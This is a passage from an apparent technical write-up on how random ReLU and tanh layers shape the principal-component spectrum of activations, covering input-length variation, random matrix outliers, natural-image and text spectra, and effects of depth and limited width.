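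Widening the layer removes this concentration. If the layer is much wider than its 512-dimensional input, each input direction receives almost the same share of the variance, about 73%/512. The top ten PCs then explain only 1.4% of the variance, less than the 2.0% explained by the top ten PCs of the input.

A symmetry argument also explains why no centered PC can dominate. *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions* (Xie, Liang and Song, 2016) studies inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and a kernel (a measure of the similarity between two inputs) that depends only on the angle between them. No input direction is special, so the eigenvalues come in large groups of equal values, and a plot of the spectrum looks like a staircase. The paper's kernel uses the derivative of ReLU, but the symmetry applies equally to a very wide ReLU layer, where the top eigenvalue belongs to the mean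 and the next $d_0$ are equal to one another. One of these $d_0$ can explain a large share of the variance only if the input has few dimensions.

### Inputs of different lengths

All of this assumes that the inputs have almost the same length. Isotropic Gaussian inputs do in high dimensions. With 512 coordinates, the standard deviation of their length is about 3% of the mean. Real inputs can vary far more in length, for example when some raw images have much higher contrast than others.

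Suppose each input is multiplied by a random factor $r$, independent of its direction, with mean 1 and standard deviation $v$. Ignoring the small variation in length already present, $v$ is the coefficient of variation of the input lengths. Doubling the input to a ReLU layer without biases doubles its output, so the average output for inputs with factor $r$ is $r/\sqrt{2\pi}$ per unit. These averages lie along the mean direction, farther from the origin for longer inputs. Subtracting the overall average centers them at zero but doesn't reduce their spread.

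The spread along the line contributes $v^2/(2\pi)$ of variance per unit. The mean square output is now $(1+v^2)/2$, because the average of $r^2$ is $1+v^2$, so the total variance per unit is $(1+v^2)/2 - 1/(2\pi)$. The share of the centered variance that lies along this one direction is therefore

$$\frac{v^2/(2\pi)}{(1+v^2)/2 - 1/(2\pi)} = \frac{v^2}{\pi(1+v^2) - 1}.$$

For $v = 0.5$, this is 0.0398 divided by 0.4658, or about 8.5%, at any large width. At width 512, with a 512-dimensional input, PC2 would explain about 0.6% and the top ten PCs together about 13%. The effect fades quickly when the lengths are more alike:

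| Coefficient of variation of input length | Share of centered variance along the mean direction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 1.0 | 18.9% |

The share cannot exceed $1/\pi$ (about 32%), so differences in length alone cannot make one direction explain most of the variance after a single ReLU layer.

Subtracting a constant from the activation function does not solve the problem. With ReLU minus 0.399, the average output over all inputs is zero, but the average for inputs with factor $r$ is $0.399(r-1)$, which still depends on length. Tanh avoids the problem because its outputs average to zero at every input length. Rescaling all inputs to the same length before the layer also works.

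### When one eigenvalue separates from the rest

Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, makes these estimates more precise. Its main object here is the conjugate kernel, which for $n$ inputs is the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the layer's activation vectors, usually divided by the width. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the uncentered second-moment matrix, up to a constant factor. In a large random layer, nearly all the eigenvalues fill a continuous range called the bulk, and any outside it are called outliers.

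The bulk turns out to be simple. According to *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights* (2025), Pennington and Worah were the first to study it, and Péché then showed that a linear model with added noise has the same limiting spectrum. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, write the approximation as

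$$\sigma(WX) \approx b\,WX + a\,N,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, $X$ holds the inputs, and $N$ is independent Gaussian noise. The number $b^2$ is the linear share of the variance and $a^2$ is the rest. For ReLU, they are 0.73 and 0.27. The bulk of a nonlinear layer's spectrum therefore looks as though the layer had applied a random linear map and then added noise in every direction. It has a finite upper edge, so no single eigenvalue inside it can take up a large share of the variance in a wide layer.

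Most of this theory excludes the 32% effect by assumption. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, require an activation function with mean zero and warn that without this condition, very large eigenvalues may appear that typically carry no information. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed Semicircle Law and Concentration of Nonlinear Random Matrices*, similarly shift and scale ReLU to rule out what they call a trivial spike.

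Outliers can still occur when the mean is zero. Benigni and Péché trace them to the quadratic part of the activation function, the part proportional to $z^2 - 1$. If the function has no such part, as with tanh, the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk. Otherwise, an outlier may separate from the bulk, depending on the layer's dimensions and the kurtosis of the inputs and weights. Kurtosis is the fourth moment of a mean-zero variable divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1 for a variable that is always +1 or −1.

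Kurtosis matters because it determines how much the inputs' lengths vary. For an input with $d_0$ independent coordinates, the variance of the squared length divided by its squared mean is $(\text{kurtosis} - 1)/d_0$. Inputs made entirely of +1s and −1s all have the same length, so they produce no outlier of this kind. The outlier from the inputs is thus a small version of the length effect described above.

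The weights produce an outlier in the same way. Some units have longer weight vectors than others, so the units' average outputs differ slightly even when the activation function has mean zero. These differences are the same for every input, so subtracting each unit's average removes them. Cranston and colleagues find both effects in pure noise. Their theorem allows two "uninformative" outliers, whose eigenvectors overlap with two patterns over the inputs. The first pattern is constant, so centering removes it. The second is a random unit's average output for each input, which varies only with the input's length and so remains after centering.

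For an activation function with no linear part, Benigni and Péché give an exact threshold. Let $q$ be the quadratic share of its variance, and let $\kappa$ be the larger of the two kurtoses minus 1. With total variance 1 per unit, an outlier separates when

$$\alpha = \frac{q\,\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{d_0} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

and its eigenvalue is then $(1+\alpha)(d/n+\alpha)/\alpha$. A wider layer or a larger sample makes separation easier.

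One of their simulations uses the purely quadratic function $(z^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$, Gaussian weights, and inputs with a kurtosis of 2. The width equals the input dimension, and there are about 14 inputs per unit. Two outliers appear above the bulk, which ends at 1.60. The formula gives 2.14 for the larger outlier, which comes from the weights. With the kurtosis of the inputs, it gives 1.71 for the other.

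But an eigenvalue of 2.14 is only about twice the average, so in a layer of width 512 it would account for 0.4% of the variance. In this theory, an eigenvalue is an outlier if it lies clearly outside the bulk, even if it explains little of the variance. The eigenvalue due to the mean of a ReLU layer, by contrast, grows with the width, so it keeps a fixed share of the variance.

ReLU and GELU layers probably do not produce these small outliers when the inputs are pure noise. Cranston and colleagues show that none can appear when the quadratic share of the variance is smaller than the linear share, whatever the ratio of inputs to dimensions, because the linear part already stretches the bulk past where the outlier would be. The quadratic and linear shares are 26% and 72% for GELU, and 23% and 73% for ReLU. In a square ReLU layer with Gaussian inputs, the variation in input length adds only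 0.08 to the variance along the mean direction, while the linear part alone produces a variance of about 1 along its strongest direction. The absolute value has no linear part, and 88% of its variance is quadratic, so this result does not rule out outliers for it.

The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, but ReLU has a kink at zero. Cranston and colleagues regard this as a technicality, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU, and one of their simulations supports this view. With 5,000 inputs and a ReLU layer of width 15,000, the bulk of the spectrum followed the prediction. Two outliers also appeared near their predicted positions, but they came from clusters that the researchers had built into the data.

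None of these results covers inputs whose lengths differ as much as in the 8.5% example. Wang and Zhu assume that the squared deviations in length, summed over all the inputs, stay below a fixed bound as the number of inputs grows. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, this sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The length direction then keeps its share of the variance however wide the layer is, and becomes PC1 once the layer is wide enough.

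## How much of the concentration comes from the data?

When the inputs are natural images, most of the concentration comes from the data. The first 16 principal components explain about 72% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and a random ReLU layer should preserve roughly three-quarters of that share. In a layer of width 512, 16 components should therefore explain about 53% of the activation variance, compared with less than 6% if the same layer is fed isotropic noise. Text inputs to a transformer are also unevenly distributed, because a few tokens are very common.

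### Why a random layer keeps the shape of its inputs

For any two inputs, the product of a random unit's two weighted sums is a noisy estimate of the inputs' inner product, up to a constant factor. A wide layer averages hundreds of these estimates, so the errors mostly cancel. With 512 units, the typical error for two nearly perpendicular inputs is about 4% of the product of their lengths. Inner products determine all the lengths and angles in a cloud of points, so a wide random linear layer roughly preserves the cloud's shape.

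The same averaging works after an activation function, except that the result is now a function of the inner product. Guth and colleagues use this to show why two wide random networks produce rotated copies of the same activations. For ReLU, if the pre-activations have variance 1 and the cosine similarity of the inputs is $\rho$, the average product of a unit's two outputs is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi} + \frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

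The constant term comes from the mean activation, so centering removes it. The linear term is a quarter of the inputs' inner product, so it carries the input covariance into the next layer. The quadratic term is small unless the inputs point in similar directions. At $\rho = 0.1$ it adds 0.0008, compared with 0.025 from the linear term.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and one direction holds 30% of their variance. The linear part of a ReLU layer accounts for 73% of the centered output variance, and 30% of that lies along the image of the strong direction:

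$$0.73 \times 0.30 \approx 0.22.$$

PC1 therefore explains about 22% of the variance in any sufficiently wide layer, which at width 512 is more than 100 times the isotropic share. If the inputs vary a lot in length, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the linear share falls slightly, to about 67%, and PC1 explains about 20%.

### How concentrated natural images are

Neighboring pixels in an image usually have similar colors. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) describes two regularities behind this similarity. The statistics of a large image collection are about the same everywhere in the frame, which makes the principal components approximately waves. Power also falls as spatial frequency rises, so the lowest-frequency waves have the most variance. The leading components are therefore broad patterns of light and dark, and fine detail appears in much later ones.

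The resulting concentration is strong in several image collections:

| Images | Dimensions | PCs counted | Share of variance | Isotropic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 10 | about 50% | 1.3% |
| | | 50 | over 80% | 6.4% |
| Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 16 | about 72% | 0.5% |
| | | 512 | about 98% | 16.7% |
| Photographs cropped to one object | 4,800 | 1 | about 24% | 0.02% |
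| | | 5 | about 40% | 0.1% |

The digit figures come from *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026), and the CIFAR-10 figures from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). In the cropped photographs analyzed in *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022), PC1 separates dark images from bright ones.

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds that the covariance eigenvalues of face photographs and ImageNet patches roughly follow a power law, although individual pixels have comparable variances. Images therefore already have both properties that researchers see in random networks, with variance concentrated in a few PCs but spread across the coordinates.

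*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) fits a power law with an index of −1.35 to eigenvalues 11 through 200 of CIFAR-10. The fit is very close. If all 3,072 eigenvalues followed it, the first 16 PCs would explain 73% of the variance, almost exactly the measured share. About 5% would lie beyond the 512th PC, but the measured share is 2%, so the far end of the spectrum must fall faster than the power law.

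*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports similar power-law spectra in varied image collections, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Uncorrelated Gaussian data do not have such a spectrum.

### What text brings with it

Measurements for text are harder to interpret, because words have to be turned into vectors before computing a covariance. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, embedded Wikipedia articles with GPT-2 and found that the covariance eigenvalues of the 768-dimensional vectors follow a power law from about the tenth onward. They presumably used the trained GPT-2, so its training may have produced some of this structure.

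Token frequencies alone should concentrate the variance, even if the embedding is random. Random vectors of width 512 are nearly perpendicular to one another. A token that makes up 5% of a text puts 5% of the embedded points in the same place, so it contributes about 5% of the total variance along one direction.

Under Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for word counts, the frequency of the *r*-th most common word is proportional to 1/*r*. If GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens followed this law, the ten most common tokens would make up about 26% of the text. The top ten PCs of the randomly embedded tokens would then also explain about 26% of the centered variance, compared with 2.0% for isotropic data. Real token counts depart from Zipf's law, especially among the most common tokens, so this is only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

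Many transformers add position embeddings to the token vectors, which can change this figure a lot. Suppose the position embeddings are random, have the same variance as the token vectors, and cover 1,024 equally common positions. Half the variance then comes from them and is spread over the whole space, so the top-ten share falls to about 14%. With only a few dozen positions, that half would lie in a few dozen directions, much as in the parentheses task that Zhong and Andreas used.

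Repetition within a document can also increase the concentration. A page about whales uses "whale" far more often than English text in general, so a sample drawn from a few documents can be more concentrated than text as a whole.

In Zhong and Andreas's language model, the top ten principal components explain 43.0% of the variance in the trained embedding. A substantial part of that share could have been present before training if the test inputs had the token frequencies of ordinary text.

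### How a power law passes through random layers

For inputs with a power-law spectrum, the nonlinear part of the layer is concentrated as well. Paquette and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs whose *j*-th covariance eigenvalue is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$. The layer has Gaussian weights and a polynomial activation function of degree *p*, and the input must have enough dimensions relative to the layer's width. For nearly all *j*, the *j*-th eigenvalue of the output is then of the order of

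$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the same as in the input, and the logarithm slows the decay only slightly. This is because the quadratic part of an activation function depends on products of two input coordinates, whose variances are roughly products of two input eigenvalues. If a few input eigenvalues are large, a few of these variances are large too. With isotropic inputs, the variances are all equally small, and the quadratic part looks almost like noise.

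The theorem holds with or without centering, since the mean affects only one direction. However, it determines each eigenvalue only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't give a figure for the share of variance that the top ten PCs explain.

ReLU is not a polynomial, but it behaves like one in simulations. In Paquette and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian inputs, a single random ReLU or tanh layer flattened the fitted slope by at most 0.26. When they passed centered CIFAR-10 images through four random layers of width 1,024, the slope of the centered spectrum went from −1.35 at the input to −0.95 with ReLU and −1.07 with tanh.

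These fits start at the eleventh eigenvalue, so they exclude the top ten components. If the fitted lines also held for those ten, their share of the variance would fall from about two-thirds in the images to about 35% after four ReLU layers, which is still about 35 times the isotropic share.

A nonlinear layer can also extend the power law to more directions. Maloney and colleagues sent 15,000 CIFAR-10 images through random layers wider than the 3,072-dimensional input. A linear layer cannot create new directions, so every eigenvalue beyond the 3,072nd was zero. With ReLU, the power law continued farther as the layer widened, until it was limited by the number of images. The new eigenvalues are small, so they only slightly reduce the top ten components' share of the variance.

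### When random layers lose weak structure

Random layers can erase weaker structure in the data. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) derives the bulk of the spectrum at each layer from the bulk at the layer before. First, each eigenvalue's distance from 1 shrinks to a fraction $b^2$ (the linear share) of what it was. Then the layer's finite width spreads the eigenvalues out, as in the Marchenko-Pastur law. If the activation function has no linear part, $b^2$ is zero, and the bulk of the output spectrum doesn't depend on the input spectrum.

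This theory assumes that different inputs are almost perpendicular, but natural images are not. For their main comparison with CIFAR-10, Fan and Wang first removed the ten leading PCs of the images, because these produce large inner products between images. The theory therefore matches real images only after this step has removed most of the concentration.

Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, extend the analysis to spikes, which are outliers among the input eigenvalues. A spike could come from two clusters in the data, for example. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

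- The weights are independent Gaussian variables, and every layer's width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, *n*.
- The inputs have lengths close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another.
- The number of spikes is fixed, and their eigenvalues stay bounded as *n* grows.
- The activation function is smooth, with mean 0 and variance 1 for Gaussian pre-activations. It has a linear part but no quadratic part.

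Tanh satisfies the last condition once rescaled, but ReLU does not.

Under these assumptions, the theorem predicts the position of each spike at every layer, and how closely its eigenvector still matches the original pattern over the inputs. The simplest case is one in which all the other input eigenvalues equal 1. An input spike of size $\lambda$ first shrinks to

$$\ell = 1 + b^2(\lambda - 1).$$

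It then remains visible after a layer of width *d* only if

$$\ell > 1 + \sqrt{n/d}.$$

This is the same detection threshold that applies to small samples, with units in place of samples. Each unit is one random measurement of the data, and a narrow layer has too few units to reveal a weak pattern.

For tanh, $b^2$ is about 0.93, so a spike of size 2 shrinks to 1.93. That is below the threshold of 2 for a layer with as many units as inputs, so the spike is lost. It survives in a layer four times as wide, where the threshold is 1.5, but the squared cosine between the new eigenvector and the original is only 0.56. A spike of size 3 survives in both layers, with a squared cosine of 0.46 in the narrower layer and 0.82 in the wider one.

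Each further layer multiplies the squared cosine by another factor below 1, so a weak pattern fades with depth, and a spike that disappears at one layer does not reappear at a later one. Wang and colleagues tested this on clustered data with random tanh networks between 2,048 and 10,240 units wide. The wider networks preserved the pattern through more layers.

This theorem mainly explains the loss of weak patterns, because its spikes are tiny compared with those in real images. With 5,000 inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 5,000, so a spike of size 3 accounts for 0.06% of the energy. A direction with a 30% share would have an eigenvalue of 1,500, and the inputs would no longer be nearly perpendicular, so the theorem does not cover it. If the formula still held roughly, such a direction would pass through a wide layer almost unchanged.

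A pattern in the data can survive a random layer without being useful for the task. Cranston and colleagues gave a random ReLU layer data with four clusters and assigned opposite clusters to the same class. The top two PCs of the activations reflected the arrangement of the clusters and separated all four. But neither PC lined up with the class labels, and the two together did not separate the classes linearly.

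### Separating the data from the network

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to pass several kinds of input through the same untrained network and run centered PCA on each set of activations. Isotropic noise gives the concentration that the network produces by itself. Natural inputs add whatever the data contribute. Shuffled inputs can show which features of the data matter, but the result depends on how the researcher shuffles them:

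- One fixed rearrangement of the pixels, applied to every image, only relabels the input dimensions. The covariance eigenvalues stay the same, and so does the expected result in a fully connected random network. A convolutional network is different, because its filters combine neighboring pixels.
- A new random rearrangement for each image destroys the spatial patterns, but each image keeps its average brightness and its contrast. Brightness remains as one strong direction, and differences in contrast still make some inputs longer than others.
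- Exchanging the values of each pixel between images, separately for every pixel, removes all the correlations. What remains is the variance of each pixel, which is fairly even across natural images, so the result should be close to that for isotropic noise.

For text, shuffling the order of the tokens leaves their frequencies unchanged. Testing the effect of frequency requires tokens drawn with equal probability.

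There seems to be no well-known study that compares natural, shuffled and isotropic inputs in this way. In the closest test, Paquette and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix. After one random ReLU layer of width 3,000, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent. Edges, shapes and objects therefore had almost no effect beyond their contribution to correlations between pairs of pixels. They had more effect with a cubic activation function, where the eigenvalues for real images were up to 30% higher than for the noise.

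*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) trains separate networks on natural images, shuffled images and white noise. It tests whether those networks treat incomplete shapes as complete, and does not examine the spectra of their activations. Its shuffling also appears to use the same rearrangement for every image, which would be of little use as a control in a fully connected random network.

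## What does stacking many random layers do?

Each random ReLU layer makes the activations for different inputs more alike. Inputs that start at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.87 after ten wide layers, and about 87% of the energy then lies along the mean direction. Subtracting the mean removes that direction, and in a very wide network the remaining variance can stay evenly spread at any depth. Depth concentrates the remaining variance if the inputs differ in length, or if the network is too narrow for its depth. These results are for networks without skip connections or normalization.

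### How inputs become more similar

Take two inputs at an angle $\theta$ to each other. A very wide random ReLU layer without biases changes the angle to $\theta'$, where

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) derives this map from a formula that Cho and Saul published in 2009. The map does not depend on the variance of the weights, because larger weights lengthen the activation vectors without changing the angles between them.

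Inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so their similarity after one layer is $1/\pi$, or 0.318. Putting each result back into the formula gives 0.494 after two layers, 0.605 after three, and 0.681 after four. The similarity reaches 0.872 at layer 10 and about 0.996 at layer 100.

For a large set of mutually orthogonal inputs of equal length, these numbers are also the share of energy along the mean direction. This is because that share is almost exactly the average similarity over all pairs, and every pair in this set has the same similarity $\rho$ at any given layer.

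The similarity approaches 1 slowly. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, prove that in a very deep ReLU network the remaining gap is close to

$$1-\rho \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2\ell^2}$$

at layer $\ell$. The formula is only accurate at large depths. At layer 10 it gives a gap of 0.44, when the true gap is 0.13. At layer 100 it gives 0.0044, compared with a true value of about 0.0036.

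The angle approaches zero slowly because each layer has less effect than the one before. In Jakub and Nica's small-angle approximation for a very wide network, one layer reduces the squared angle by a fraction of about $2\theta/(3\pi)$, which gets smaller as the angle $\theta$ does.

### Why the centered variance can stay evenly spread

The $n \times n$ matrix of similarities between these inputs has 1 on the diagonal and $\rho$ everywhere else. One of its eigenvectors has the same value for every input, and its eigenvalue is $1+(n-1)\rho$. The other $n-1$ eigenvalues all equal $1-\rho$. Centering sets the first eigenvalue to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the centered spectrum is flat apart from that zero.

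With 500 inputs, every principal component therefore explains 1/499 of the variance, or 0.2%, whether the network has one layer or a hundred. Depth reduces the total variance to about 0.4% of the energy by layer 100, but it does not change how that variance is distributed. In an uncentered analysis of the same activations, one direction would explain 99.6% of the energy.

A dominant centered PC in a very wide network therefore requires some inequality among the inputs. They could have unequal similarities, for example because they form clusters. Suppose there are two equally large clusters, and two inputs have a similarity of 0.5 if they are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. All the inputs have the same length. If the similarities at some layer are $s$ within clusters and $t$ between them, the direction that separates the clusters explains

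$$\frac{s-t}{2-s-t}$$

of the centered variance when there are many inputs. This is one third at the input. Running both similarities through the ReLU map reduces it to 27% after one layer and 11% after ten. Both similarities approach 1, but the difference between them shrinks faster than their distance from 1. This fits the flatter spectra that Paquette and colleagues found after passing CIFAR-10 images through four random ReLU layers.

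Differences in length have the opposite effect. Suppose the inputs are mutually orthogonal, but their lengths have a coefficient of variation $v$. The formula for a single layer generalizes to any depth if $1/\pi$ is replaced by the current similarity $\rho$, so the share of centered variance along the mean direction is

$$\frac{v^2\rho}{1+v^2-\rho}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches $v^2$ and the share approaches 100%. In a deep layer, all the activation vectors point in nearly the same direction, but doubling an input still doubles its activation vector. The vectors therefore lie close to a line through the origin and differ mainly in length.

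These are the results at very large width:

| Layer | Energy along the mean, equal inputs | PC1, equal inputs | PC1, two clusters | PC1, lengths with $v = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.2% | 27% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 0.2% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.2% | 18% | 30% |
| 10 | 87% | 0.2% | 11% | 58% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |

"Equal inputs" are 500 mutually orthogonal inputs of the same length. The last two columns show that depth can weaken or strengthen a centered PC, depending on what produced it.

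Even small differences in input length can produce most of the variance in a deep enough network. With $v = 0.1$, the share of variance along the mean direction is 0.5% after one layer, 6% after ten and about 73% after a hundred. If the inputs to a deep plain ReLU network are raw images, PC1 may mostly measure each image's contrast. Rescaling the inputs to equal length removes this effect in a very wide network. Biases also weaken it, because doubling an input no longer exactly doubles the output.

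### Order and chaos in tanh networks

Tanh networks can bring inputs together or push them apart, depending on their initialization. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied networks whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$ and whose biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Tanh limits how large an output can be, so the lengths of different activation vectors converge, often within four layers. The similarities between the vectors typically take about 20 layers to settle.

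Whether nearby inputs converge depends on the number

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,z)^2\right],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of tanh, $q$ is the mean square of the pre-activations once it has settled, and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. One layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby points by $\chi$ on average.

- When $\chi < 1$, the network is in the ordered phase. Any two inputs converge, and their similarity approaches 1.
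- When $\chi > 1$, the network is in the chaotic phase. Nearby inputs separate, and their similarity approaches a fixed value below 1. Larger weights lower this value, while larger biases raise it, because every input receives the same biases.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that the similarity approaches its limit exponentially. In the ordered phase, its distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every $-1/\ln\chi$ layers, or 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$. This number grows without bound as $\chi$ approaches 1, the boundary that researchers call the edge of chaos. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks much deeper than this number of layers could not be trained, which is one reason to initialize a network near the edge.

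At the edge, the gap shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Hayou and colleagues show that it is of order $1/\ell$ for smooth activation functions such as tanh and $1/\ell^2$ for ReLU, so a deep tanh network can keep its inputs distinct through more layers than a ReLU network can.

In a very wide ordered network with biases, nearly all the energy ends up along the mean direction, but centered PCA subtracts the mean. Once the inputs are close together, each layer multiplies every squared distance by the same factor $\chi$. The centered cloud shrinks without changing shape, so each PC keeps its share of the variance.

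In the chaotic phase, all pairs of distinct inputs approach the same similarity. As in the earlier case of equal similarities, this makes the centered spectrum flatter, here with increasing depth. Poole and colleagues illustrate this with inputs arranged in a circle, which has all its variance in two directions. At layers 5 and 10 of a network with large weights, the circle had become a tangled curve, with its variance spread more evenly over the leading directions.

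The spectrum also flattens at the edge of chaos. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) reports that the gap there approaches $1/(\kappa\ell)$ regardless of the original similarity, where $\kappa$ is a constant of the network. Pairs that started with different similarities therefore end up with almost the same one.

Percentages of explained variance don't measure how much variance is left. With $\chi = 0.9$, a hundred layers reduce the squared distance between nearby points to less than 0.003% of its original value. A PC might explain 30% of the variance at both the first and last layers, even though almost no variance is left at the last. Reports of the PCs' shares should therefore include the total centered variance as a share of energy.

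### What happens when the width is limited

The analysis so far assumes layers wide enough for random errors to average out. In narrower layers they do not, so pairs of inputs that would be equally similar in very wide layers end up with slightly different similarities, and these differences accumulate over many layers.

The effect is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which has no activation function. A linear network of depth $L$ multiplies its input by $L$ random matrices. Suppose every layer has width $d$ and every weight has variance $1/d$. Each layer then multiplies the squared length of a vector by a random factor with an average of 1. But the average logarithm of that factor is about $-1/d$, because a fall reduces the logarithm by more than an equally large rise increases it. As Caesar explains, the squared length therefore shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-1/d}$ per layer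 in a typical network, even though its average over many networks does not change. The average stays the same because the squared length grows a lot in a few networks.

Now follow two vectors. After one of them has passed through a layer, the part of the other that is perpendicular to it has only $d-1$ dimensions left to land in. This lowers its average squared length by a factor of $(d-1)/d$, which takes roughly another $1/d$ from the logarithm. The energy in the strongest direction therefore changes by about $-1/d$ per layer on a logarithmic scale, and the energy in the next direction by about $-2/d$. After $L$ layers, the ratio between the two largest covariance eigenvalues is roughly

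$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2} \approx e^{L/d}.$$

At width 512, this factor is 1.02 after ten layers, 2.7 after 512 layers and 20 after 1,536 layers. The third eigenvalue is smaller than the second by about the same factor, and so on. At a depth of 1,536, PC1 would then explain around 95% of the variance. These figures come from long-run growth rates, so they are only a rough guide for any one network, and they leave out the unevenness present after a single layer. But they show that one PC explains most of the variance only when the depth is at least comparable to the width.

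A group of ten PCs can stand out much sooner. Each linear layer adds about $1/d$ to the reciprocal of the participation ratio. For isotropic inputs with $d_0$ dimensions, the result after $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{d_0} + \frac{L}{d}.$$

This has the same form as the correction for small samples that Chun and colleagues derived, with one extra term for every layer.

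With 512 input dimensions and ten layers of width 512, the participation ratio falls from 512 to about 47. In random matrix theory, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues is the Fuss-Catalan distribution, which implies that the top ten PCs explain about 36% of the variance, compared with 7% after one layer and 2% in the input. PC1 explains less than 6%. Ten random linear layers can therefore substantially concentrate the centered variance, even with isotropic inputs and without any single PC standing out.

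If the layers are ten times as wide but the input is the same, the participation ratio is still 256 after ten layers. The centered spectrum stays nearly flat only if the width is large compared with the depth times the number of input dimensions. A network can be much wider than it is deep and still not meet this condition.

The random stretching in each matrix causes all of this. If the weight matrices were random rotations, a linear network would keep the spectrum exactly flat at any depth. Such orthogonal weights also help in nonlinear networks. Caesar finds that limited width moves the edge of chaos in tanh networks toward larger weights, and that the measured shift is about four times smaller with orthogonal weights than with Gaussian ones.

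### The same effect in ReLU and tanh networks

Jakub and Nica calculate how limited width changes the angle between two inputs in a ReLU network. For small angles and large widths, the average change in one layer is

$$\ln\sin^2\theta' \approx \ln\sin^2\theta - \frac{2\theta}{3\pi} - \frac{2}{d}.$$

The middle term is the infinite-width effect, which shrinks with the angle. The last term is the same at every layer, so the angle eventually decreases exponentially, roughly as $e^{-L/d}$. In a very deep network, the infinite-width term is about $2/\ell$ at layer $\ell$, so the two terms are equal when the depth is about equal to the width. Beyond that depth, the infinite-width formula greatly underestimates how similar the inputs become.

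The angle also varies a lot between networks. For small angles, each layer adds about $8/d$ to the variance of $\ln\sin^2\theta$. After 30 layers of width 256, the standard deviation of this logarithm should be about 1, so a squared angle can easily be two or three times larger or smaller than its typical value. Jakub and Nica tested their predictions on 5,000 random networks of this width, starting from an angle of 0.1 radians. The distribution at layer 30 closely matched their calculation, while the infinite-width theory predicts no variation.

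Vanishing angles seem to matter for training too. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures on each of three image datasets, and the architectures with smaller predicted angles at initialization tended to be less accurate. They trained each network for only one epoch, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to slower learning.

A narrow ReLU network also gives inputs of equal length activation vectors of different lengths. Each layer makes some vectors slightly longer than others, and later layers preserve the differences. For orthogonal inputs of equal length, ten layers of width 512 should produce a coefficient of variation in length of about 0.11, which is enough to put about 7% of the centered variance along the mean direction. Rescaling the inputs cannot prevent this, because the differences arise inside the network.

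In tanh networks, Caesar describes the logarithm of the squared distance between two inputs as a random walk. Infinite-width theory predicts that small distances stay the same at the usual edge of chaos, but in simulations of width-64 networks, the typical squared distance fell by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers. About two-fifths of the walk's variance comes from an offset that all pairs of inputs in a network share, which only changes the overall size of the cloud of activations. The rest differs from pair to pair, so it makes the similarities unequal and can concentrate the centered variance.

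### Does the dimension keep falling?

In *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, Huang (2018) calculates the centered participation ratio in random tanh networks with weakly correlated Gaussian inputs. The participation ratio falls from layer to layer at every width tested, and simulations with 100,000 inputs agree closely with the theory.

Huang's approximation for wide layers gives a simple rule. If $D_\ell$ is the participation ratio at layer $\ell$, then

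$$\frac{1}{D_{\ell+1}} \approx \frac{1}{D_\ell} + \frac{\Upsilon}{d}.$$

Here $\Upsilon$ is the average fourth power of the activation function's slope, divided by the square of the average squared slope. It equals 1 for a linear network, and the formula then reduces to the rule for random matrices. It is larger than 1 whenever the slope varies between units. A unit in the flat part of tanh passes on little of the variation it receives, so the layer behaves as though it had fewer units.

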